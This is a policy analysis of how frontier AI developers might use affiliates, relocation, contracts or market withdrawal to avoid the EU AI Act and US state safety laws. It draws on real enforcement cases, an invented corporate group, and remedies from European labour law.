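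Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a deeper problem with thresholds based on training computation, which may no longer track ability well. Newer models gain much of their ability from extended reasoning during use, and these thresholds may not capture that. Caputo also suspects that regulators rely in practice on knowing the few leading companies. If so, a known group would gain little by splitting up in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below the threshold. California's current definition gives regulators no such power, so they cannot use it to cover a group that falls below the state's threshold.

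### Keeping the model inside the group

A developer may keep its most powerful model for its own work instead of selling it. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators see least of this kind of use, although its risks can be greater. Companies often use versions internally that do not refuse harmful requests. They may also let a model change their code or start new training runs, which no outside customer could do.

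1. **Unclear scope.** It is often uncertain whether internal use triggers a duty, and where research ends and use begins.
2. **Fixed checks on a changing system.** A company might assess a model in January and retrain it every day in February. If it treats each change as minor, it need not report anything until the next scheduled summary.
3. **Missing information.** A model on sale attracts users, journalists and researchers. A model inside a company does not, so regulators may not know that it exists.

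| | When internal use comes under the rules | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably when a company in the EU uses the model in its own system | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but detailed reports only once the model is on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter, and incident reports within 15 days |
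| New York, RAISE Act (due January 2027) | As in California, for models with a link to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a registration every two years |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Developers must take part in testing, but the ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves their custody | Code, data and weights on request |

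California and New York both require developers to review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Under the federal bill, officials could demand the weights of a secret model, but only if they already knew which company had one.

Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for the provider's own use. It exempts some purely internal use, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This makes their reading stronger for the largest models, which are the ones that matter here. Their reading still requires a link to the EU, and if only staff in San Francisco use the model, it's hard to see what the company has put into service in Europe.

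Corporate structure can make it less clear what counts as internal use. If a company that trains a model passes it to a sister company that does research, a lawyer could call this internal use by the group or a release to another company. California would require a public report for a release, so splitting the group could add a duty. If the transfer counts as internal use, the training company would have to describe risks that arise on its sister company's computers.

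California protects employees who assess the risk of serious incidents when they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. If a group employs its safety team through a company that did not train the model, the team's protection could be disputed. Posted workers had the same problem when the company that signed their contract was not the one directing their work.

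### The taxonomy of Yew and colleagues

Yew and colleagues sort such moves into three tiers by how much of the AI Act a firm avoids. They call the conduct "avoision", meaning behaviour that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and they include only strategies that also make economic sense for the firm.

| Tier | The firm's aim | Example under the AI Act | Earlier example from another field |
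|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | To stay outside the Act | Put a person abroad between the system and the EU customer | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which the rules didn't cover |
| Exemptions | To qualify for an exemption | Label commercial work as research, or call a model open-source when few can use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
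| Categories | To fall under lighter duties | Stay below the computation threshold, or choose tests on which the model does badly | Chrysler designed a car so that US environmental rules classed it as a light truck |

The taxonomy is largely hypothetical. Yew and colleagues say there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, and they support many of their examples with cases from other fields. They also warn that courts may reject some of the strategies. Their evidence of a motive is weak for the biggest developers. They cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000, which would matter to a start-up but hardly to a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. A large developer would more likely want to avoid a delayed release or an outside evaluation.

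Most of the strategies do not require a second company. A haulier that wanted to pay Cypriot contributions had to put a Cypriot employer on the contract, but an AI developer can often get a similar result by changing the model, the tests or the description of the product. A regulator that only studied company registers would miss these changes.

### One invented group under two laws

Take an invented group called Larkfield. It has trained one model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $4 billion a year from customers.

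| Company | Location | Role | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Inc. | California | Parent, which also sells outside Europe | $2.5 billion from customers |
| Larkfield Training | Canada | Trained the model and owns the weights | $200 million, all from sister companies |
| Larkfield Hosting | Malaysia | Runs the servers | $300 million, all from sister companies |
| Larkfield Europe | Ireland | Resells the model in the EU | $1.5 billion from customers |

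The model is at sixteen times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Larkfield Training is probably the provider under EU rules, because it developed the model and supplies it to a reseller in the EU. The Commission could also argue that the parent is the provider because it had the model developed. This affects the maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is $120 million if the whole group's turnover counts, but €15 million if only Larkfield Training's counts, because 3% of its turnover is just $6 million.

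Under California law, Larkfield Training is a frontier developer because it trained the model. Its own revenue is below $500 million, but it is a large frontier developer because its affiliates' revenue also counts.

| Change | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The next training run moves to Japan | No change | No change |
| The servers move to another country | No change | No change |
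| Larkfield Europe orders the next model and sells it under its own name | Larkfield Europe becomes the provider, and its own turnover supports a fine of up to $45 million | No change |
| Two subsidiaries each do half of the training | The model stays over the threshold | Unclear, since neither passes 10²⁶ alone |
| Larkfield sells Larkfield Training to several investors, none of whom controls it | Larkfield Training is still the provider, but the case for counting the group's turnover disappears | Larkfield Training is no longer a large developer once its former affiliates' revenue stops counting |
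| The group stops selling in the EU and clearly excludes it | The model's duties end, along with $1.5 billion in revenue | No change |
| Only staff in California use the model | Probably no duties | Internal-use duties remain, but a public report may not be due |
| The EU gets only a small model, trained on the large one's output with 8 × 10²⁴ operations | Lighter duties, unless the Commission designates the small model | Duties for the large model remain |

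Moving the registered office changes nothing in either column. The posting rules had a weaker starting point, because a new registered office could change which country's social security system covered a driver. Leaving the EU market avoids the rules, but it costs the group more than a third of its revenue.

The small model is a harder case for the EU. The developer would have lighter duties for the product it offered European customers, while the large model behind it stayed in California. To impose stricter duties, the Commission would have to know enough about the small model to designate it.

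Selling Larkfield Training has the largest effect in California. The company would still have to publish a report for each new model and report serious incidents. It would no longer have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries about internal use, and it would no longer face the penalties of up to $1 million that apply to large developers.

In the AFMB case, a haulier could change the result only by actually giving up control of its drivers. Larkfield would likewise have to give up control of the company that builds its product. But it could keep much of its influence by contract, for example as the only customer, as the owner of the servers or with a right to approve each release. The outcome would depend on whether this influence, which would not appear in the shareholder register, still counts as control.

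## What AI companies have done, and what holds them back

Larkfield is invented, but real AI companies have tried several of the same tactics, mostly to get around privacy, investment or export rules. There seems to be no documented case of a leading developer moving its training to another country, or to a sister company, to escape a safety law. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about the future, because such laws are new and outsiders might never notice a transfer between affiliates.

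| Case | Rule at stake | Did corporate structure matter? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Italy | Privacy | Little | Italy restricted the service and other countries opened investigations |
| Clearview AI | Privacy | Little | Large fines, apparently unpaid |
| ClothOff | Privacy, fake sexual images | Yes | Court and regulatory action against operators who are hard to reach |
| Manus | Investment and technology transfer | Yes | China made Meta undo its purchase |
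| Chinese groups renting chips abroad | US export controls | Yes | A US rule now looks at the parent company |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Merger control | Yes | No full merger review in the UK or Germany |
| OpenAI's Irish company | Privacy | Yes | Ireland became the lead regulator |
| Models kept out of the EU | Mainly privacy and competition | No | Delays and partial releases |

### Refusing to accept a country's authority

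In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days. Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind it for information. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them (Garante Privacy, 2025). The authority called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted the companies' use of Italian users' data the same day. Its formal decision, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025), declared that use unlawful and warned of criminal and administrative penalties.

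DeepSeek's argument was poor because EU privacy law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It also exposed DeepSeek to more regulators, since a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator there, while one without can face every national regulator at once. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists investigations in twelve other EU countries. In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated, suspending new downloads in February 2025 and restoring them in April after changing its privacy practices.

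These orders could apply to DeepSeek's own app, but the company had also published its model's weights, so anybody could run a copy on their own servers.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €95 million between 2022 and 2024. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU privacy law did not cover it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying Clearview had ignored the European fines.

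Clearview challenged its British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. It held that UK privacy law could apply because Clearview's clients use its tool to monitor people's behaviour. A regulator can win on jurisdiction and still collect nothing if the company has no money or customers in the country.

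Developers that want European customers are easier for regulators to reach. Character.AI is an American service that lets users chat with invented characters. Italy fined its operator €158,000 in July 2026, partly for being slow to appoint a representative in the EU and partly for failings in its protection of minors, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

### Hiding behind shell companies

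The security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) predicted that AI would develop an offshore industry like the one that helps rich people hide money. In *Offshore*, he imagined a holding company in Bermuda that licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and channels its profits through Guernsey.

The closest real examples are "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Guardian found in 2024 that some payments to ClothOff, one of the best known, went through a London company that appeared to be a front. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered ClothOff's operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. That month, lawyers from a Yale clinic sued the company on behalf of a New Jersey teenager whose classmates had made fake nudes of her. The lawyers believe the people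 behind it live in Belarus.

A nudify service can use corporate structure the way a dishonest labour agency used a letterbox company, leaving victims to sue a company that has an address but no staff or assets there. It can hide this way because it needs few staff and little computing power. The developer of a leading model would find this harder, because its investors, cloud providers and business customers all need to know whom they are dealing with. Nussbaum was also less worried about these developers, which have a lot to lose, than about smaller firms that would get hold of the technology later.

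### Moving the company: Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. The company does not train its own model and runs its agent on Western ones, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Engineers at a Beijing company reportedly developed the first version of the agent.

In spring 2025 the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus. Semafor reported that the US Treasury asked about the investment and that Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards. Crellin explains that the move got the company around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for at least $2 billion.

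On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it, although both companies were registered outside China. The agency gave no reasons. According to an analysis published by Chambers, a legal publisher, it probably reasoned that Chinese law covers foreign investment made "indirectly" and takes into account who gains actual control. The order also referred to the Manus "project" instead of the Singapore company, so the agency could treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one matter.

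That resembles the AFMB ruling on the Dutch hauliers, but it is harder to predict. The EU Court of Justice named the facts that counted, while the Chinese order did not explain how much past activity in China is enough. Chinese law also allows no appeal. According to Semafor, Manus had obtained Beijing's approval for the move itself. Beijing objected when Manus sold the business to an American company less than six months later.

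The order worked, but slowly. Reuters reported on 11 August that Manus was separating from Meta and would delete some users' data, and Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. China also had leverage that a labour inspector or the AI Office lacks. *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'* (Forster and Kua, 2026) cites a report that two of the founders could not leave China during the review.

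Beijing had tolerated moves to Singapore by other Chinese firms, including the clothes retailer Shein. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, points out that an AI firm's sensitive asset is its research capacity, meaning its engineers, know-how and access to computing power. This helps explain why Beijing acted on a company with only 105 employees. The rules concerned national security and investment, but a government could in principle enforce safety rules the same way.

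### Renting chips through foreign subsidiaries

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips. For years the controls mainly covered shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in data centres in South-East Asia. This is probably the clearest case of AI companies moving training abroad because of a rule, although the rule was meant to hold back Chinese AI, not to make models safe.

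The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore gets the same treatment as its parent. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

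The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, at a single data centre or across several linked ones. A group could try to rent less than that in each of several unconnected data centres. The law firm already advises operators with more than one site to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also calls the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

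A second American rule deals with letterbox companies more directly. The government keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology, and a listed company could once set up a new subsidiary that was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it less than two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects to the trade truce between the two countries. An ownership rule is fairly easy to write, but this one has been suspended for most of the time since it was issued, as part of a trade deal.

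### Influence without control

Larkfield could escape some of California's duties by selling its training company and keeping its influence through contracts. Competition authorities have already judged arrangements of this kind. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of these deals fell outside merger law.

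The British authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but decided that this was not control. Microsoft had invested billions, supplied all of OpenAI's computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27%.

This doesn't prove that Microsoft designed the deal to avoid a review, although Vaithyanathan notes that advisory firms increasingly recommend using deal structure to manage that risk. Brazil took a different view of Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection and ordered a review because the economic substance looked like an ordinary takeover.

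The affiliate clauses in the American safety laws also depend on control. If a court applied a test as strict as the British one, it would not add a backer's revenue to a developer's. That could matter for a young developer with a rich backer and few customers, but not for OpenAI, which earns far more than $500 million by itself.

### Choosing a regulator

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a fine OpenAI said it would appeal, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had changed its structure in February 2024, when its Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data. This made the Irish regulator its lead authority under EU privacy law. The Italian authority fined OpenAI for its conduct before the change and passed the file to Ireland.

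Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, so Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study the politics of AI regulation, go too far in claiming that technology companies have captured the Irish regulator and prevented it from enforcing privacy law. There are also ordinary reasons to set up an Irish company, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI chose Ireland for a lenient regulator. Having a lead regulator in one country also doesn't always stop other countries' regulators from acting. Italy fined Meta €805 million in November 2026, although Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin (Teraz.sk, *Taliansky úrad na ochranu údajov udelil firme Meta pokutu 805 miliónov*, 2026).

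This route is less useful for avoiding the AI Act's safety duties. The AI Office enforces them for the whole EU, so a model's provider gains nothing by choosing Dublin over Rome.

### Keeping models out of a market

Some companies withhold a product instead of arguing about who is responsible for it. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. Apple held back its AI features in the EU that year because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms, then released them there in April 2025. Lancieri and colleagues also mention that Google and Meta left China because they would not accept its censorship laws.

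Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but it let Europeans use products that other firms built on them. Under the European Commission's later guidelines, that exclusion would probably not be enough, because an exclusion must also cover products that contain the model.

A developer can withdraw a product from a country without setting up another company or writing a special contract. Withdrawal does not take away the country's control over the product, though its residents may lose something useful.

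### When complying, evading or leaving pays

Lancieri and colleagues describe these choices as a game with a fixed order of moves.

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Each company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its rules to conduct abroad.
4. A company that still finds the rules too costly can leave the market.

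The game can end with no regulation, compliance, some companies complying while others evade, or withdrawal. The American chip controls reached the third move when Washington extended its rules to foreign data centres after Chinese groups began renting chips there. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance or when they fear the government will respond with stricter rules.

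The model has no figures, so this example uses Larkfield. The group has revenue of $4 billion a year, $1.5 billion of it from the EU. The example assumes that Larkfield keeps 30% of its European revenue as profit after paying for servers. It also assumes that safety testing delays each year's new AI model by a month, which costs a month of European profit, and that the tests and reports cost another $2.5 million. A company that evades the rules is assumed to have a 25% chance each year of being caught.

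Italy's penalty against Meta is one guide to the size of the fine. Teraz.sk puts that penalty at about 0.47% of Meta's worldwide revenue, and the same share of Larkfield's revenue would be $18.8 million. The maximum under the AI Act would be $120 million if the whole group's turnover counts.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | $37.5m for the delay + $2.5m | $40m |
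| Evade, with a fine like Meta's | 25% × $18.8m | $4.7m |
| Evade, with the maximum fine | 25% × $120m | $30m |
| Evade, with the maximum fine and a year off the market | 25% × ($120m + $450m) | $142.5m |
| Leave the EU | 30% × $1.5bn | $450m |

On these assumptions, a fine alone does not deter Larkfield. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above one in three. If the fine were similar in size to Meta's, Larkfield would save money by evading even if it were certain to be caught. The same is true if a small affiliate counts as the provider and the maximum falls to about $15 million.

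If regulators can take a model off the market, adding a year's lost profit to the maximum fine, a 7% chance of being caught is enough to make compliance cheaper than breaking the rules. Splitting up the corporate group can reduce the fine but doesn't protect European revenue, which depends on the model being on sale. Leaving the European market is by far the most expensive choice, so a threat to leave is not very credible unless compliance costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

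The result depends heavily on the delay. If compliance cost only the €400,000 in the estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, it would be the cheapest choice in every row. A month's delay might also cost less than assumed here if customers wait. The comparison ignores the chance that a public breach would lead to stricter laws, and it ignores reputation, which matters to a company that sells to banks and governments.

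### What ties developers down

Industry groups often warn that strict rules will make companies relocate, which is different from leaving a market. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the app developers' trade association ACT, predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies the EU's rules for large platforms. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since expanded there.

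Large developers would find it hard to move because few places can host them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with specialised AI chips. Connecting a new site to the electricity grid can also take years. Manus could move within months partly because it rented other companies' models and had no training clusters of its own.

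Export controls, though unrelated to safety, discourage American developers from moving their headquarters abroad while still letting them train models there. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American developer can therefore still build a data centre in Malaysia, but it could lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape American safety laws. Some buyers evade the controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up.

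Staff are more mobile than data centres, though moving thousands of people is harder than moving a hundred. Customers remain the strongest tie.

Warnings about relocation are more plausible for young companies. A founder who has not yet hired anyone can choose a country with lighter rules with almost no difficulty, and nobody would count that as a relocation. Lancieri and colleagues think the Trump administration's deregulation may encourage companies to move operations to the United States.

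On the other side, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Abiri is arguing against deregulation, and acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review of that research found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. There is also no sign that many German meat plants moved abroad after the 2021 ban on subcontracting. This is not direct evidence about AI safety laws, but it gives little support to predictions that AI companies would leave in large numbers.

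In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. The weaker SB 53 became law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Such a warning can be worth making even if the company never intends to move, because it is easy to make and hard for lawmakers to check.

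## Which labour remedies would work on AI developers

Some European responses to letterbox companies worked better than others, and each depended on a condition that an AI regulator may not be able to meet. No study has compared them directly, so the ranking below is a judgement.

| Rank | Labour response | Evidence that it worked | Condition it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules that follow the place of work or the real employer | Strong for pay rules, which cut postings to Germany sharply. The real-employer test rests on a court ruling, with no data on its effects | The client needs the work done in a particular place |
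| 2 | Bans on subcontracting, and liability up the chain | Good for the German meat ban, poor for chain liability | The plants stay where they are, and somebody keeps reliable records |
| 3 | Inspections and shared records | A few well-documented successes and no overall measure | The home state wants to help |
| 4 | Substance tests | Weak, since officials mostly refused certificates for other reasons | The test measures something expensive to fake, such as customers at home |

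### A representative or a real local company

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a letterbox company is the authorised representative, which may be a small service firm whose staff have never worked on the model. A substance test would require more, such as a local company with employees, money and some authority over the product.

Privacy law shows what can happen when a law requires a company to have a representative but doesn't settle whether the representative is liable. World Compliance, an American company, owns a database of profiles that businesses use to check people for links to money laundering. Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile and sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions. In May 2021 the English High Court threw out the claim.

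According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, the judge thought a representative was much more than a postbox, because it must keep the foreign company's records and cooperate with the regulator. But privacy law gives it no power to correct or delete the data, so it cannot take the place of the company, which can. Rondón's best argument was a sentence in the law's preamble saying that the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company broke the rules. The judge held that a preamble could not create a system of liability that the articles left out. JD Supra expected an appeal in early 2022, but there seems to be no published appeal ruling.

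EU courts don't have to follow an English court. But Article 54 of the AI Act describes the representative in nearly the same words as privacy law, as someone regulators can address "in addition to or instead of" the foreign company, and it doesn't mention liability either. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, argues that representatives can be fined because the Act's general article on penalties lists them. However, that article refers to representatives for high-risk systems, and a separate article covers fines for general-purpose models.

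EU lawmakers have been clearer in other fields.

| Law | What the representative answers for |
|---|---|
| Privacy law (GDPR) | Its own record-keeping and cooperation, but not the foreign company's breaches, on the English reading |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Checking and keeping documents, and answering the AI Office |
| Medical devices | Defective devices, jointly with a foreign manufacturer that has broken its duties |
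| Online services (Digital Services Act) | Breaches of the Act, and the provider must give it enough powers and resources to comply with decisions |
| Electronic evidence in criminal cases | Ignored orders, jointly with the service provider |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) contains the medical rule, and Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the rule for online services. The evidence rule is the newest. The European Parliament summarises its joint liability, and Digital Policy Alert's *Transposition period concludes for Directive (EU) 2023/1544* reports that existing providers had until August 2026 to name someone.

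A representative that shares liability has a reason to read a client's safety documents before accepting it, and to refuse if they look bad. But shared liability helps only as far as the representative can pay. If the invented Larkfield group appointed a service firm with $100,000 in the bank, joint liability for a $120 million fine would add almost nothing to what a regulator could collect. Workers have the same problem when the company above their employer is also a letterbox company.

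Lawmakers could require AI developers to provide insurance or a bank guarantee, as careful builders require of their subcontractors. The Čepelnik ruling against withholding payments protected a firm based in another EU country. A Californian developer could not rely on the ruling in the same way, but might invoke a trade agreement.

A staffing rule that only counted desks in Dublin would repeat the mistake of the posting rules, which a company can largely satisfy with a room and a clerk. The stricter test in Team Power Europe was based on the activity that earned the agency its money. For an AI safety rule, the equivalent question is whether anyone in the local company can see the test results and take the model off the market. A local company with that authority and enough money would be clearly better than a representative that only forwards letters. It would also cost more, which matters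 to small developers, so the requirement makes most sense for models with systemic risk.

Some developers will not appoint a representative. When a foreign website that published people's phone numbers and addresses had no EU representative, the Dutch privacy authority ordered it to appoint one or pay €20,000 every two weeks, up to €120,000, according to JD Supra's *Who, Sir?*. The penalty would stop growing after twelve weeks. The AI Act provides a stronger remedy. Friedl notes that the authorities can restrict or prohibit a model whose provider has no representative.

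### Rules that follow the market

The EU already applies the best-supported labour remedy to AI, since its safety duties depend on selling a model in Europe.

To close the remaining gaps, Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that the Act still covers an AI system when a person or ordinary software stands between it and the European customer. They also want technical standards to specify how to count computation when a developer spreads training over many devices. Both changes would be fairly cheap because they clarify existing duties and need no new agency.

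The larger gap is that a model can cause harm in a country where it is not sold. Suppose a developer sells its model only in Brazil, and a customer there uses it to attack a hospital network in Austria. The Austrian authorities can prosecute the attacker if they can find him, but they could not have made testing a condition of sale, because the model was never sold in Austria. Labour law rarely faces this problem, because the underpaid builder and the building are in the same country. The same problem arises when a company keeps a model for its own use or a model escapes during testing.

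California's trigger requires no sale, so it fills much of the gap, but mainly for governments with jurisdiction over developers' staff and offices. If Austria copied the law, it might have no developers to apply it to. South Korea's law is broader because it covers foreign activity that affects Korean users, but a government still has to collect the fine, which European regulators have apparently failed to do with Clearview.

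### Asking who controls the developer

The control test from the AFMB case could also show which company should answer for a model.

| AFMB's question about a driver | Question about a model | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority over him? | Who decides when to train and release it? | Board minutes, internal messages |
| Who bears the cost of his wages? | Who pays for the computing power and the researchers? | Cloud invoices, group accounts |
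| Who can dismiss him? | Who can shut it down or delete the weights? | Licences between affiliates, access logs |

The AI Act has no such test, apart from a hint in the Commission's guidelines. California's SB 53 comes a little closer. DLA Piper (2025) points out that it covers a company that "initiated" the training of a model as well as one that carried it out, and this could include a parent that ordered and paid for the work.

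A more ambitious idea is to regulate the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Like Caputo, they think training computation has become a poor guide to a model's ability. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was fairly small but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because its training had taught it to reason before answering.

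They also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are more dangerous together than apart, such as a very capable one that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a weak one that knows about them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the letterbox objection, that a developer could spread its budget over several companies. Their illustrative definition is vulnerable to this because it refers to "an individual or entity". Three sister companies that each spent $400 million would all fall below the threshold, though the group had spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this.

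- Courts can "pierce the veil", which means making a company's owners answer for its debts.
- In a bankruptcy, they can pool the assets of related companies.
- Labour law can treat closely integrated companies as one employer.
- Banking regulators look at who controls a bank, however the group is arranged.

Their strongest argument is that only five to ten American firms develop models at the frontier, so an evasive split would be obvious. The legal techniques are less reassuring. Courts are reluctant to pierce the corporate veil and usually do it after something has gone wrong, while a regulator needs to know in advance who must file a report. Lawmakers could solve most of the problem by adding the words "together with its affiliates", which California already uses when counting revenue. Companies tied by contract rather than ownership would still escape, and for those a regulator would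 need questions like the ones in the table.

A spending test also misses some developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for the biggest spenders would cover too few developers if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they have no very good answer to this problem.

### The clause in SB 1047

California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable in some cases. The rule applied if the companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure stood in the way of collecting penalties or damages, or of enforcing a court order.

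Suppose Larkfield Training, which earns only $200 million a year from its sister companies, caused $1 billion of damage. Without the clause, the victims might get only what that company owned. The clause would let them also claim against the parent, if they proved why the group had put the model there.

The clause's weak point is that it requires proof of motive. Larkfield could say that it chose Canada for its engineers or its electricity prices, and few firms write down that they want to avoid liability. In the AFMB case, the Dutch authorities did not have to prove a motive, only how the hauliers and drivers worked in practice. A stronger clause would drop the motive requirement and apply whenever the parent controlled the model and the subsidiary could not pay. It would be harsher on groups with innocent reasons for their structure, but they would pay only when a subsidiary had broken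 the law and could not cover the cost.

The clause also determined only who would pay, and would not have made a sister company a developer with its own duties. SB 53 dropped both the clause and the earlier bill's duty to take reasonable care. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law "does not impose downstream liability" on developers.

### Hosts, app stores, resellers and customers

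Chain liability in AI could apply to several kinds of company between a developer and the public. These companies differ in what they know and what they can do.

| Company | What it can see | What it can do | How a developer gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | How much computing power a customer uses, and who pays | Cut off the servers | Use its own data centre, or several hosts |
| App store | The app and its privacy terms | Remove the app | Offer a website |
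| Reseller | The contract, and any test results it asks for | Stop selling | Sell directly |
| Business customer | How well the model does the job | Buy from a competitor | Find other customers |

SB 1047 would have put duties on the first of these. Anyone running a large cluster of computers would have had to check the identity and payment details of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether they meant to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's work promptly.

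The penalties were small. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the penalty for a cluster operator's first violation was at most $50,000, or 0.05% of that amount. The operator's duty also applied only when a single customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so two sister companies that each rented half of that power from a different host might have escaped notice.

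App stores can help a regulator when the developer is out of reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China. She had first asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app or comply, but it did neither. The Digital Services Act required Apple and Google to examine her report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Removal would have made the app harder to find, but it would not have affected DeepSeek's website or the copies of its model on other people's servers.

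Full liability, which makes the host or customer pay for the developer's breaches, would probably work worse in AI than in construction. A main contractor can choose among many subcontractors and demand a guarantee, whereas a bank that wants a leading model has only a few sellers to choose from and little power over any of them. The sums could also be much larger in AI. A builder can pay sixteen workers their missing wages, but a reseller could not pay for a major accident and might not find an insurer.

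A narrower duty is more promising. Lawmakers could forbid hosts, app stores and resellers to deal with a model whose developer has not filed the reports required by law. They would only have to check whether the model was on a public list, not judge whether it was safe. In Slovenia, the checks that worked best were also ones that an official could do by looking something up. The duty would not stop developers from filing false reports, so inspections would still be necessary.

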